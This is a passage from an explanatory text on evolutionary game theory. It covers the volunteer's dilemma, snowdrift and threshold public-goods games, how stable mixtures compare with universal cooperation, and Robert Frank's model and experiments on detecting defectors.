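The effect disappears if the whole population forms a single group. Everyone then receives the same benefit, so cooperators always earn c less than defectors, even if the public good is so productive that each contributor gets back more than c from their own contribution. A defector who started to contribute would gain, but everyone else would gain more, and evolution depends on relative payoffs. These mixtures therefore need a population that plays in many separate groups.

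### The volunteer's dilemma

Returns diminish most sharply when one contribution is enough and any others are wasted. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced this game as the volunteer's dilemma. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) connects it with diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead.

Archetti (2009), in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, illustrates the dilemma with a group of prisoners who will all spend ten years in jail unless at least one confesses. Anyone who confesses serves one year, and the others go free. Biological examples include alarm calls and the replication enzymes that viruses produce when several infect the same cell.

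Let b be the benefit to each member if somebody volunteers. A volunteer always earns b − c. A defector earns b unless none of the other N − 1 members volunteers, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(N − 1). The two types earn the same when

b(1 − x)^(N − 1) = c

so the equilibrium share of volunteers is

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

The discounting model gives the same result if w = 0 and each member's benefit is b/N. The chance that nobody in a group volunteers is (1 − x*)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

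For the prisoners, confessing costs one year and saves ten if nobody else confesses, so c/b = 0.1.

| Group size | Share who volunteer | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

In a larger group, each individual volunteers less often, and the group is also more likely to end up with no volunteer at all. At equilibrium, a player must be indifferent between volunteering and relying on the others, so the probability that none of the others volunteers must equal c/b, whatever their number. The whole group fails only if this player doesn't volunteer either. If c/b is 10%, a player in a pair volunteers 90% of the time, which cuts the risk of failure from 10% to 1%. In a group of 50, the player volunteers only 5% of the time, which hardly reduces the risk.

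*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments with people usually confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically don't find that larger groups fail more often.

The formula also implies that groups fail less often when failure is worse. If the prisoners faced 100 years instead of ten, c/b would be 0.01. In a group of ten, 40% would confess, and the chance that nobody did would fall from 8% to 0.6%. Archetti calls a deliberate increase in the harm from failure "brinkmanship". When one volunteer is needed, brinkmanship leaves the players no better off, because their expected sentence is one year either way.

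### Sharing the cost among many

The N-person snowdrift game extends the two drivers' game to larger groups. Clearing the road is worth b to every driver, and if i drivers shovel, they split the work c equally, so each does c/i. If b is greater than c, a stable mixture exists for every group size N of two or more. A lone shoveller earns b − c instead of 0, so cooperators can invade. If everyone else shovels, a driver who stays in the car still gets home and avoids c/N of work, so defectors can invade too.

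With b = 3 and c = 2, half the population shovels when groups are pairs, as before. The share falls to 30% in groups of three and 8% in groups of ten. In the volunteer's dilemma, where each shoveller bears the full cost instead of splitting it, the share is lower still, at 33% in pairs and 4% in groups of ten.

In large groups, the share of cooperators shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, show that the average number of shovellers per group, y, then approaches the solution of

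y/(eʸ − 1) = c/b

When b = 3 and c = 2, very large groups have an average of about 0.76 shovellers (y), so about 47% of them have none, compared with 25% of pairs.

### Groups of varying size

These calculations assume that all groups are the same size. Fontanari and Santos studied casual groups, like those that pedestrians form on a pavement or children form on a playground. Lone individuals join these groups, and members leave and are alone again. Group membership changes much faster than behaviour, so each player's payoff is an average over many groups of different sizes.

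Time spent alone strongly favors cooperators. A lone cooperator clears the road and earns b − c, while a lone defector has nobody to rely on and earns 0. In the simplest version of the model, individuals are either alone or in pairs. If b = 3 and c = 2, and players have a partner in 80% of their games, the equilibrium share of cooperators rises from 50% to about 63%. If they have a partner in half of their games or fewer, cooperators take over.

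Universal cooperation is stable only if some players are sometimes alone. If every player always has at least one partner, a single defector among cooperators gets the whole benefit at no cost, so defectors can invade whatever the distribution of group sizes.

Fontanari and Santos also let groups attract newcomers in proportion to their size. Universal cooperation is then stable whenever c/b is below about 0.61, even if the average group becomes arbitrarily large. This result depends on how the model assigns players to games. It first draws a group size and then fills the group with random players, so a game played alone counts as much as a game in a large group. If the model instead picks a random individual and uses that individual's group, the group is usually large. Everyone then cooperates only if c/b is less than the fraction of groups with a single member, which approaches zero as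 the average group grows. The second method seems more realistic for a population in which everyone always belongs to some group.

### Thresholds and tipping points

Some public goods are produced only if several individuals contribute. A lone wolf, for instance, is unlikely to bring down an elk. Archetti and Scheuring describe the simplest case, which Bach and colleagues analysed. Each member of a group of three receives b if at least two contribute. Contributors lose c whether or not the group succeeds.

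A contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two members contributes. If neither does, the group fails anyway, and if both do, it succeeds anyway. The chance that exactly one contributes is 2x(1 − x), so cooperators and defectors earn the same when

2x(1 − x) = c/b

If c/b = 0.32, the solutions are x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. At x = 0.1, a contribution is decisive 18% of the time, which is too rarely to cover the cost, so cooperation declines. At x = 0.5, it is decisive 50% of the time, and cooperation spreads. At x = 0.9, it is again decisive only 18% of the time, because the others usually succeed without help, and cooperation declines. The stable mixture is therefore 80% cooperators, and 20% is a tipping point.

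Universal defection is also stable. A rare cooperator is almost always grouped with two defectors, so it bears the cost without any benefit. Lowering the cost doesn't change this, because the chance of being decisive approaches zero as cooperators become rare, while the cost does not. Cooperation can start only if something other than selection, such as chance or the arrival of a group of cooperators, raises the share of cooperators above the tipping point.

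Neither of Motro's two cases covers this game. The first contributor adds nothing, the second adds b, and the third adds nothing, so returns first increase and then diminish. The increasing returns produce the tipping point, and the diminishing returns produce the stable mixture.

Changing the cost moves the two equilibria in opposite directions:

| c/b | Tipping point | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
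| 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Above 0.5 | None | None |

Suppose a population is at the stable mixture of 80% cooperators and the cost of contributing slowly rises. The share of cooperators falls gradually to about one half. A contribution is decisive at most half the time, so once c/b exceeds 0.5, the cost of contributing always exceeds its expected benefit, and cooperation collapses to zero.

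If c/b then falls back to 0.32, the mixture with 80% cooperators is possible again, but the population doesn't return to it because cooperators are now below the tipping point of 20% and continue to decline. Archetti and Scheuring call this hysteresis, which means that the state of the population depends on its history as well as on current conditions. If the rise in cost is short enough that more than 20% of the population still cooperates when it ends, cooperation recovers by itself.

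Vaccination may be a partial parallel. *Public Goods Games in Disease Evolution and Spread* (Morison, Fic and colleagues, 2025) treats herd immunity as a public good with a threshold, since a disease can't persist once enough people are immune. It also describes a model by Bauch and Earn in which vaccination rates drop easily during a scare about side effects but are hard to restore afterwards. But in that model, how risky people think the vaccine is drives the changes, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work.

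### Thresholds in larger groups

The same reasoning works for any group size and any threshold k. A contribution is decisive if exactly k − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute, and at equilibrium the probability of this is c/b. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, show that for thresholds above one and below N, this probability rises from zero to a single peak at x = (k − 1)/(N − 1) and then falls to zero. If c/b is below the peak probability, there is a tipping point to the left of the peak and a stable mixture to the right. If c/b is above the peak probability, everyone defects.

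For a fixed threshold, the peak falls as groups get larger. With a threshold of two, it is 0.5 in groups of three and 0.44 in groups of four, and it approaches 0.37 in very large groups. If c/b = 0.4, only groups of up to seven can sustain a mixture. If c/b = 0.32, a mixture exists at every group size.

Larger groups are also less likely to succeed at the stable mixture, as in the volunteer's dilemma. At c/b = 0.32, a group of three reaches the threshold of two contributors about 90% of the time and a group of four about 78% of the time. Nöldeke and Peña proved that the chance of success falls with group size for every threshold above one, until the group is so large that the mixture disappears. They see this as confirming the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups are less able to further their common interests.

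If every member must contribute (k = N), no stable mixture exists, because a contribution is most valuable when everyone else contributes. The game is then an N-player stag hunt.

More complicated benefit curves can produce several stable mixtures in the same game. Hauert and colleagues note that a game with N players can have up to N − 1 equilibria between all defectors and all cooperators, and these alternate between stable mixtures and tipping points. Which mixture the population reaches depends on where it starts.

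### Do most public goods allow a mixture?

Archetti and Scheuring combine most of these games in one model. As the number of contributors grows, the benefit follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near its maximum. One parameter sets how steep the curve is, and another sets the number of contributors at which it is steepest. A very flat curve is close to the linear game, and a very steep one is a threshold game. Returns diminish if the steepest point is near zero contributors and increase if it is near the full group size.

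In groups of 20 where the benefit curve is steepest at ten contributors, a stable mixture and universal defection are both possible outcomes when the cost of contributing is 5% of the maximum benefit. When the cost is 30%, only universal defection is stable. The steepness of the curve has little effect on the proportion of cooperators in the mixture unless the curve is almost straight. Archetti and Scheuring conclude that threshold games approximate many social dilemmas well, while the linear game is a very special case.

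Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020) argue in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* that most public goods in biology are nonlinear, so cooperators and defectors can often coexist without relatedness, repeated encounters or any other form of assortment. They say they know of no linear public good in nature. The effect of a growth factor on a cell, for example, usually follows an S-shaped curve as the factor's concentration rises. A few watchful birds can detect a predator almost as well as a whole flock, and beyond a certain number, extra hunters add little to the chance of a kill.

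The evidence for nonlinearity is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that a stable mixture exists. Increasing returns don't produce one, and diminishing returns do so only if the cost of contributing falls in the right range. If the cost is too high, everyone defects, even when the benefit curve bends strongly. With an S-shaped curve, the population may also need to start above a tipping point. Archetti and colleagues accept that nonlinear benefits are not always enough. Their example is the sterile workers of ants and other social insects, which live in huge groups. They attribute the workers' sacrifice of reproduction to kinship.

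To predict a mixture, we need to know both the cost of cooperating and how the benefit depends on the number of cooperators. The cost is much harder to measure in the field. Archetti and colleagues illustrate this with data on how wolves' chance of killing an elk depends on the number of hunters. In their model, nobody hunts if the cost of taking part is more than about 20% of the value of a guaranteed kill. Between about 8% and 20%, there is a stable mixture, but cooperators can't reach it from very low numbers. Below about 8%, cooperators can reach a stable mixture even when they start out very rare. Archetti and colleagues use a cost of 15% to illustrate the model, but this figure is hypothetical, so the data don't show which of the three cases applies to wolves.

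## How does a stable mixture compare with universal cooperation?

Selection takes a population to a stable mixture because cooperators and defectors earn the same there, whether or not everyone could earn more with a different proportion of cooperators. In the snowdrift game, everyone would earn more under universal cooperation, but in some other games with a stable mixture, they would earn the same or less.

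### Average payoff

When pairs form at random and a share x of the population cooperates, two cooperators meet with probability x², a cooperator and a defector with probability 2x(1 − x), and two defectors with probability (1 − x)². The members of a mixed pair earn S and T, or (S + T)/2 each on average. The average payoff in the population is therefore

x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P

Suppose that mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (R > P). Universal cooperation then gives the highest average if 2R is at least S + T, meaning that two cooperators together earn at least as much as a cooperator and a defector. The reason is that the first few defectors in a population of cooperators almost always meet cooperators, so their main effect is to turn cooperating pairs into mixed ones. If mixed pairs earn more in total, a few defectors raise the average, which peaks when the share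 of cooperators is

x = (S + T − 2P) / [2(S + T − R − P)]

In the standard snowdrift game, S + T and 2R both equal 2b − c. One driver or two may shovel, but the road is cleared either way and the total labour is c. With b = 3 and c = 2, the average payoff simplifies to

2 × [1 − (1 − x)²]

The average payoff is 2 multiplied by the chance that at least one driver in a pair shovels. Universal cooperation therefore yields 2. In the stable mixture, half the drivers cooperate, so a quarter of pairs have no shoveller and the average is 1.5. Because the population loses only when two defectors meet, a few defectors do very little harm, and with 90% cooperators the average is 1.98.

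The hawk-dove game has the same property, since a dove and a hawk together earn the same total, V, as two doves do. With V = 2 and C = 8, a population of doves would earn 1 each, compared with 0.75 at the mixture. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) mention the term "conspiracy of doves" for the idea that everyone would be best off playing dove.

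The shortfall grows with group size. For groups of N drivers, Fontanari and Santos give the average payoff as

(b − c/N) × [1 − (1 − x)^N]

With b = 3 and c = 2, universal cooperation yields 2 in pairs and 2.8 in groups of ten, because more people share the labour. The mixture yields 1.5 in pairs and only about 1.59 in groups of ten. So few people shovel that the group loses almost all of the potential gain from sharing the work.

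S + T equals 2R in these particular stories, but not in every game of this kind. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* (Arefin, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which P = 0 and T exceeds R by exactly S. If R = 3 and S = 2, then T = 5, and a mixed pair earns 7 in total while two cooperators earn 6. The average payoff peaks at about 3.06, when 87.5% of the population cooperates. Universal cooperation yields 3, and the stable mixture yields 2.5, with half the population cooperating. Arefin and colleagues call the difference between the best possible average and the average at equilibrium the social efficiency deficit, which is about 0.56 in this example.

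Universal cooperation can pay more than the mixture without being the best outcome. At the mixture, everyone earns the cooperators' average payoff, xR + (1 − x)S, which lies between R and S. Universal cooperation therefore pays more whenever R > S, as in every snowdrift game. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) counts the snowdrift game as a social dilemma when 2R > S + T. If this condition is a requirement, it excludes the standard version, where 2R = S + T, even though everyone there would earn 0.5 more under universal cooperation than at the mixture.

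### When extra volunteers are wasted

In the volunteer's dilemma, each volunteer bears the full cost c, however many others volunteer, so universal cooperation gives everyone b − c. The mixture gives everyone the same payoff on average, because volunteers always earn b − c and defectors must do equally well at equilibrium. Diekmann pointed this out when he introduced the game in 1985. Universal cooperation wastes payoffs because everyone volunteers when one person would be enough, while the mixture has fewer volunteers but wastes payoffs when nobody volunteers and the benefit is lost.

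A share between the two does better than either. The average payoff is b multiplied by the chance that somebody volunteers, minus the average cost:

b[1 − (1 − x)^N] − cx

This is highest when

1 − x = (c/(Nb))^(1/(N − 1))

For two players with b = 1 and c = 0.5, the results are:

| Share who volunteer | Chance that somebody does | Chance that both do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (stable mixture) | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
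| 75% (best share) | 94% | 56% | 0.5625 |
| 100% (universal cooperation) | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

The best share of volunteers satisfies the same equation as the stable mixture, except that Nb replaces b. A player who volunteers gains only their own benefit, b, while the group gains Nb, so too few players volunteer in the stable mixture.

The same comparison explains why brinkmanship doesn't help the ten prisoners, even though it raises the share who confess from 23% to 40%. If 40% confessed while the penalty for silence stayed at ten years, the expected sentence would fall from one year to under six months. But 40% confess only when the penalty is 100 years, so the rare cases where nobody confesses bring a sentence ten times as long.

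Diekmann suggested Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" as a possible way out of the dilemma. Under this idea, players in identical positions should assume they will all reason alike, and so choose the probability of volunteering that is best if everyone adopts it. Diekmann noted that the result is not an equilibrium. In the two-player example, a player whose partner volunteers 75% of the time earns 0.5 by volunteering and 0.75 by defecting.

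A group would do better still if exactly one member volunteered every time. The average payoff would then be b − c/N, or 0.75 in the example, but members would have to take turns or have some cue about who should volunteer.

Whether universal cooperation is worthwhile therefore depends on how the total cost changes with the number of volunteers. In the snowdrift game the total is the same for one volunteer or many, and in the volunteer's dilemma it rises with each one, but in other games it can fall. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, assume that volunteers make the task much easier for one another, as when several employees report the same wrongdoing and retaliation becomes impractical. A lone volunteer bears a cost of c, but each of k volunteers bears a cost of only c^k, where c is less than 1 and the benefit is 1.

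With two players and c = 0.3, a lone volunteer loses 0.3, while two volunteers lose 0.09 each. Universal cooperation therefore gives each player 0.91. The mixture, in which about 89% volunteer, gives 0.89. Having exactly one volunteer gives an average of 0.85, so even perfect coordination on a single volunteer would be worse than the mixture. In this model, the best number of volunteers is always either one or everybody.

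### Equality between the types

Cooperators and defectors must earn the same on average for a mixture to be stable, but individual encounters can still be unfair. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, a cooperator who meets a defector earns 1 and the defector earns 3. Under universal cooperation, both players earn 2 in every encounter.

The two types also face different risks in the stable mixture. A cooperator always gets home, while a defector has a 50% chance of staying stuck.

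When the share of cooperators is higher than in the stable mixture, defectors earn more than cooperators. At the best share in the two-player volunteer's dilemma, volunteers earn 0.5 and defectors earn 0.75. Volunteers also earn 0.5 at the mixture, so the whole gain goes to defectors. In the snowdrift game, both groups gain. At 80% cooperators, cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors earn 2.4, compared with 1.5 for both at the mixture.

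### Reliability

Universal cooperation always clears the road or raises the alarm, whereas a mixture sometimes fails to.

A mixture can become less reliable without lowering the average payoff. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer’s dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, considers animals that see a predator approaching. Each animal loses 1 if nobody gives the alarm, and an animal that calls loses 0.3. As with the prisoners, the chance of failure at the mixture rises with group size, here from 9% in pairs to 29% in groups of 50. But the average payoff is 0.7 at every group size, the same as if every animal always called, because the losses from failures cancel out the benefit of calling less often.

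The best common share gives a very different picture:

| Group size | Share who call at the mixture | Chance of silence | Best share | Chance of silence | Average payoff at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 85% | 2.3% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 32% | 2.0% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 29% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.96 |

In a group of 50, it would be best for each animal to stay silent 90% of the time. On average, about five animals would still call, compared with 1.2 at the stable mixture. The alarm would still fail occasionally, but the extra calls needed to make it completely reliable would do more harm than those failures.

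The fixed average of 0.7 depends on every individual having the same cost. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer’s dilemma*, let costs differ between players, who know only their own. The average payoff then never falls as groups get larger, although the chance of success may go up or down. In very large groups, everyone expects to do as well as a lone player with the lowest possible cost. Large groups can therefore gain from their size, unlike in the basic model, because they probably contain somebody with a low cost.

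### Resistance to invasion

Universal cooperation doesn't last in any of these games, because a lone defector does better than the cooperators around it. This is true even in a large group of drivers, where the defector avoids only a small share of the work.

In the two-player snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, defectors who start at 1% of the population reach 40% after about 6.4 units of time under the replicator dynamics. As they spread, the average payoff falls from almost 2 to 1.68. Their share grows because they earn more than the average, even though this growth lowers everyone's payoff, including their own.

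Neither cooperators nor defectors can take over a population at the stable mixture. In a two-player game, the population returns to this mixture from any starting point that includes both types. This result covers only cooperators and defectors, so a new strategy might still invade.

### Removing defectors and changing payoffs

Suppose someone removes four out of every five defectors from the snowdrift mixture. Cooperators now make up 83% of the population, and the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.94. But the remaining defectors earn 2.5 while cooperators earn 1.83, so defectors spread again, and after about 4.4 units of time the share of cooperators has fallen back to 55%. Removing every defector would keep cooperation universal only until a mutation, a newcomer or a change of mind introduced another.

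Continuously removing defectors, by contrast, has the same effect as lowering their payoff. A steady removal rate of 0.4 per unit of time is equivalent to each defector earning 0.4 less, and it moves the mixture to 70% cooperators. At a rate of 1, which equals T − R, cooperators take over. If the removal stops and any defectors remain or reappear, the mixture returns to 50% cooperators.

A lasting change in payoffs moves the equilibrium itself. With b = 3, lowering the cost of clearing the road has these effects:

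| Cost of clearing the road | Share of cooperators at the mixture | Chance that nobody shovels | Average payoff at the mixture | Average payoff under universal cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 11% | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.8% | 2.73 | 2.75 |

Lowering the cost of shovelling from 2 to 1.5 raises the average payoff at the mixture by 0.5. If nobody changed their behaviour, the lower cost would raise it by only about 0.19. The rest of the gain comes from more shovelling, which leaves fewer drivers stuck. But some drivers will still defect as long as shovelling has any cost, because staying in the car avoids it.

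Punishment can eliminate defectors. Da Silva Rocha (2016), in *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms*, models encounters between members of two separate populations. If cooperators sometimes punish defectors, everyone in both populations ends up cooperating, provided the average penalty exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator and punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's payoff too much. With b = 3 and c = 2, the average penalty must exceed 1. Once the defectors are gone, cooperators no longer lose any payoff by punishing them.

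The result is less secure if punishers are a separate type. Ordinary cooperators then leave the punishing to others, and when defectors are absent, nothing keeps the punishers common. In one of da Silva Rocha's simulations, defectors start at 1% of one population. Punishers make up 49% of the other population, less than the 60% needed to deter defection, and the defectors take over.

Rewards have to continue for as long as people cooperate. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, paying each cooperator 1 would make everyone cooperate. If everyone paid an equal levy to fund the rewards and the scheme cost nothing to run, the average payoff would rise from 1.5 in the stable mixture to 2. If running the scheme cost more than 0.5 per player, everyone would cooperate but be worse off than in the mixture.

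*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) makes this point about rewards and punishments, whether from peers or an institution. A sequel, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), examines how much an institution should spend to maximise welfare, rather than to get the most cooperation at the lowest cost. It analyses the donation game and the public goods game, which have no stable mixture of cooperators and defectors before incentives are added.

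In the volunteer's dilemma, rewarding volunteers can produce too much cooperation, even if the scheme costs nothing to run. With two players, b = 1 and c = 0.5, a reward of 0.25 raises the share of volunteers to 75%, which gives the highest average payoff. That average is 0.5625 after an equal levy on all players to fund the reward. Doubling the reward to 0.5 makes everyone volunteer, and the average falls to 0.5, the same as with no reward.

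Arefin and colleagues advise policymakers to increase the social efficiency deficit, because a larger potential gain will encourage society to change. Their own snowdrift game shows why this may not be enough. Raising R from 3 to 4 and T from 5 to 6, while keeping S at 2, increases the deficit from about 0.56 to 1, but half the population still cooperates at equilibrium. Individuals respond to the current difference between what cooperators and defectors earn, and raising R and T equally does not change that difference. Arefin and colleagues accept that in this game only a new rule, such as repeated encounters, can produce the better outcome.

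### Survival, efficiency and usefulness

Whether some cooperation survives is a separate question from whether universal cooperation is efficient (gives the highest average payoff) or whether defectors are useful to the group. Cooperators and defectors coexist if S > P and T > R. Provided that R > P, universal cooperation is efficient if 2R is at least S + T, and some defectors would raise the average payoff if S + T is greater than 2R.

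Half the population cooperates at the stable mixture in all four of these games, including the one in which drivers approach a crossroads and can slow down or maintain speed:

| Game | T, R, S, P | Average payoff at the mixture | Average payoff under universal cooperation | Best share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard snowdrift | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 100% |
| Arefin and colleagues' version | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 87.5% |
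| Volunteer's dilemma | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Crossroads | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 62.5% |

The mixture beats universal cooperation only at the crossroads, because slowing down alone is better there than slowing down together (S > R). In Arefin and colleagues' version and in the volunteer's dilemma, some defectors would raise the average payoff, but selection produces too many of them. Even at the crossroads, the mixture has more defectors than would be best.

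In the volunteer's dilemma, defectors raise the average payoff only by not duplicating what another player has already provided. MacLean and colleagues found that mixed populations of yeast grew best, but in their model of the experiment, selection does not settle at the mixture that grows best.

Being useful to the group does not explain why a type survives. Consider a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Many definitions of the game exclude such payoffs, because a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. The average payoff would be highest, at 3.25, if a quarter of the population defected. But defectors earn more than cooperators at every mix, so they take over, and everyone ends up earning 1.

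## Can a mixture persist when every encounter is a prisoner's dilemma?

A mixture can't persist if payoffs are fixed and partners meet at random, because cooperators earn less than defectors at every mix and defectors take over. It can persist only if the share of cooperators affects who meets whom or the payoffs of an encounter. In a model by the economist Robert Frank, cooperators check their partners when defectors are common. In other models, defectors drive people out of the game or shrink the population until groups are small enough that contributors gain from contributing. In still others, defectors take so much from cooperators that little is left to take.

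### Paying to inspect a partner

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. He argued that people can benefit from being known to have one. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush make attractive partners in any venture that requires trust.

If everyone could recognise honesty at a glance, cooperators would deal only with each other and defectors would die out. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank compares this to defectors being born with a D on their foreheads. In practice, investigating someone's character takes time and effort, so people don't always do it and some defectors survive.

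Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* illustrates the argument with a joint venture. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator 0. A cooperator can pay 1 to inspect others and then deal only with another cooperator.

A cooperator who inspects earns 4 − 1 = 3, whatever the mix. One who trusts a random partner earns 4x on average, where x is the share of cooperators. These payoffs are equal when x is 75%, so cooperators inspect below that share and trust above it. When cooperators inspect, defectors can deal only with each other and earn 2. When cooperators trust, defectors earn 2 + 4x on average.

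| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' behaviour | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Inspect | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Just below 75% | Inspect | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Just above 75% | Trust | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 90% | Trust | 3.6 | 5.6 | −2 |

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they inspect and earn 1 more than defectors, so they spread. Once their share passes 75%, they stop inspecting and earn 2 less, so defectors spread until cooperators start inspecting again. The population therefore stays at about 75% cooperators, just as it would if the payoff difference passed smoothly through zero, even though the two payoffs are never equal.

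If cooperators react at once, their share of the population hovers around 75%. It falls twice as fast just above that point as it rises just below it, so it is below 75% two thirds of the time. Defectors earn 2 then and 5 otherwise, which averages 3, the same as cooperators earn. If cooperators are slow to notice a change in the mix, their share swings further in both directions.

The negative frequency dependence comes from vigilance. Friedman's *The Rational Bully* describes the same feedback without numbers: when more people are dishonest, others are more attentive to honesty, which makes dishonesty less profitable.

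Frank concludes that defectors become more common as detection costs rise. If inspection costs k, cooperators stop inspecting once they make up a share 1 − k/4 of the population, which is 90% when k is 0.4 and 60% when k is 1.6. This holds only while k is below 2. Above that, a cooperator who inspects earns less than the 2 that defectors get from each other, and cooperation disappears.

Cooperators persist in Frank's model entirely because of assortment. The payoffs are those of a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, with 2 added to every payoff. Without assortment, cooperators earn 2 less than defectors. When cooperators inspect, they meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, so cooperators receive a benefit of 4 that defectors don't. After subtracting the donation cost of 2 and the inspection cost of 1, cooperators are ahead by 1. Each encounter is still a prisoner's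 dilemma, but the population is no longer well mixed. The model explains why assortment is strong when cooperators are scarce and vanishes when they are common.

### Getting started and staying honest

The single inspection fee helps cooperators when they are rare. If only 1% of the population cooperates, someone looking for a cooperator has to inspect 100 people on average, but in the example the fee is the same as for inspecting one.

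Suppose instead that inspecting each person lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.64. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator who keeps looking until they find another cooperator earns 4 − 0.64/x on average. Inspecting beats trusting when x is between 20% and 80%, but cooperators who inspect earn more than the defectors' 2 only when x is above 32%. The mixture moves to 80% cooperators only if it starts above this tipping point, so a few cooperators could not invade a population of defectors. If each inspection lowered the payoff by 1, inspecting would never beat trusting, and defectors would take over from any starting point.

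Harrington (1989) published a comment on Frank's article in the same journal, and Frank replied that year. Other critics have asked whether signs of honesty could remain reliable, since a defector who could fake them would be accepted as a partner and earn 6. Binmore (2006) wearily notes the return of the idea that people reliably signal their dispositions, which he traces back through Frank's book to the philosopher David Gauthier.

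*Defectors Cannot Be Detected During Small Talk With Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) reviews theoretical work on this problem. In one model, unconditional defectors can invade even if cooperators feel guilt and people predict each other's choices accurately. In another, deceivers and sceptics keep adapting to each other, which could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. That would be the kind of mixture Frank describes, but it would depend on deception never prevailing completely.

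Frank's mixture depends on how well people can recognise a defector, and the wider literature on how preferences evolve points to the same condition. According to *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), evolution favours pure self-interest when preferences are private and individuals meet at random in a large population, but self-interest is unstable in virtually all games if people can observe each other's preferences.

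### Can people spot a defector?

Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). The 99 participants were strangers who talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. Each participant chose in private and predicted what each partner would do, which gave 198 predictions.

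Participants cooperated in about 74% of their choices. They were right 81% of the time when they expected a partner to cooperate and 57% of the time when they expected a partner to defect, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) ran experiments with the same payoffs and kept choices secret from partners by giving each participant a single payment that combined the results of both games with a random amount. Unenforceable promises still had a large effect. When participants could promise to cooperate, 26% of students outside economics and 29% of economics majors defected, compared with 47% and 72% when they could not.

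Of the 267 participants in those experiments, 60 cooperated with one partner and defected on the other. Their cooperation depended on the partner, so it was not the fixed disposition found in Frank's model.

Later studies mostly confirm that people can predict these choices, though not very well. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three new studies. The first found no sign of accurate prediction, but the other two did. When they combined all three with the 1993 experiment and two earlier replications, the odds that a participant predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected. Leaving out the one study that revealed everyone's choices afterwards lowers the figure to 2.0.

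Sparks and colleagues also doubt that participants treat such games as one-shot. Students at the same university who have just talked for half an hour may suspect that their choice could affect them later, even if they are promised secrecy. If so, some of the cooperation may reflect concern for reputation.

People can also predict their partners' choices better than chance and still not predict well enough for cooperators to earn as much as defectors. In the 1993 experiment, partners expected 89% of cooperators and 60% of defectors to cooperate. Suppose that people had refused to play with anyone they expected to defect, that a refused player earned nothing, and that both types judged partners equally well. Since 81% of accepted partners cooperated, a cooperator would have earned about $1.62 per game played and a defector about $2.62. Defectors would have been refused far more often, but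 after allowing for refusals they would still have averaged about $1.60, compared with about $1.40 for cooperators.

People may be worse at choosing partners than these predictions suggest. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports an experiment in which participants more often rejected potential partners who intended to cooperate than those who intended to defect, which surprised the researchers. Sparks and colleagues add that predictions seem less accurate when people don't know during the conversation that a game will follow. The evidence supports Frank's assumption that people can tell cooperators from defectors to some degree, but it doesn't show that they can do so well enough to sustain a mixture.

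### Opting out

Cooperators don't need to recognise anyone if they can stay out of the game. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Christoph Hauert, Silvia De Monte, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund, 2002) adds a third type, the loner, who declines to take part and receives a small but certain payoff.

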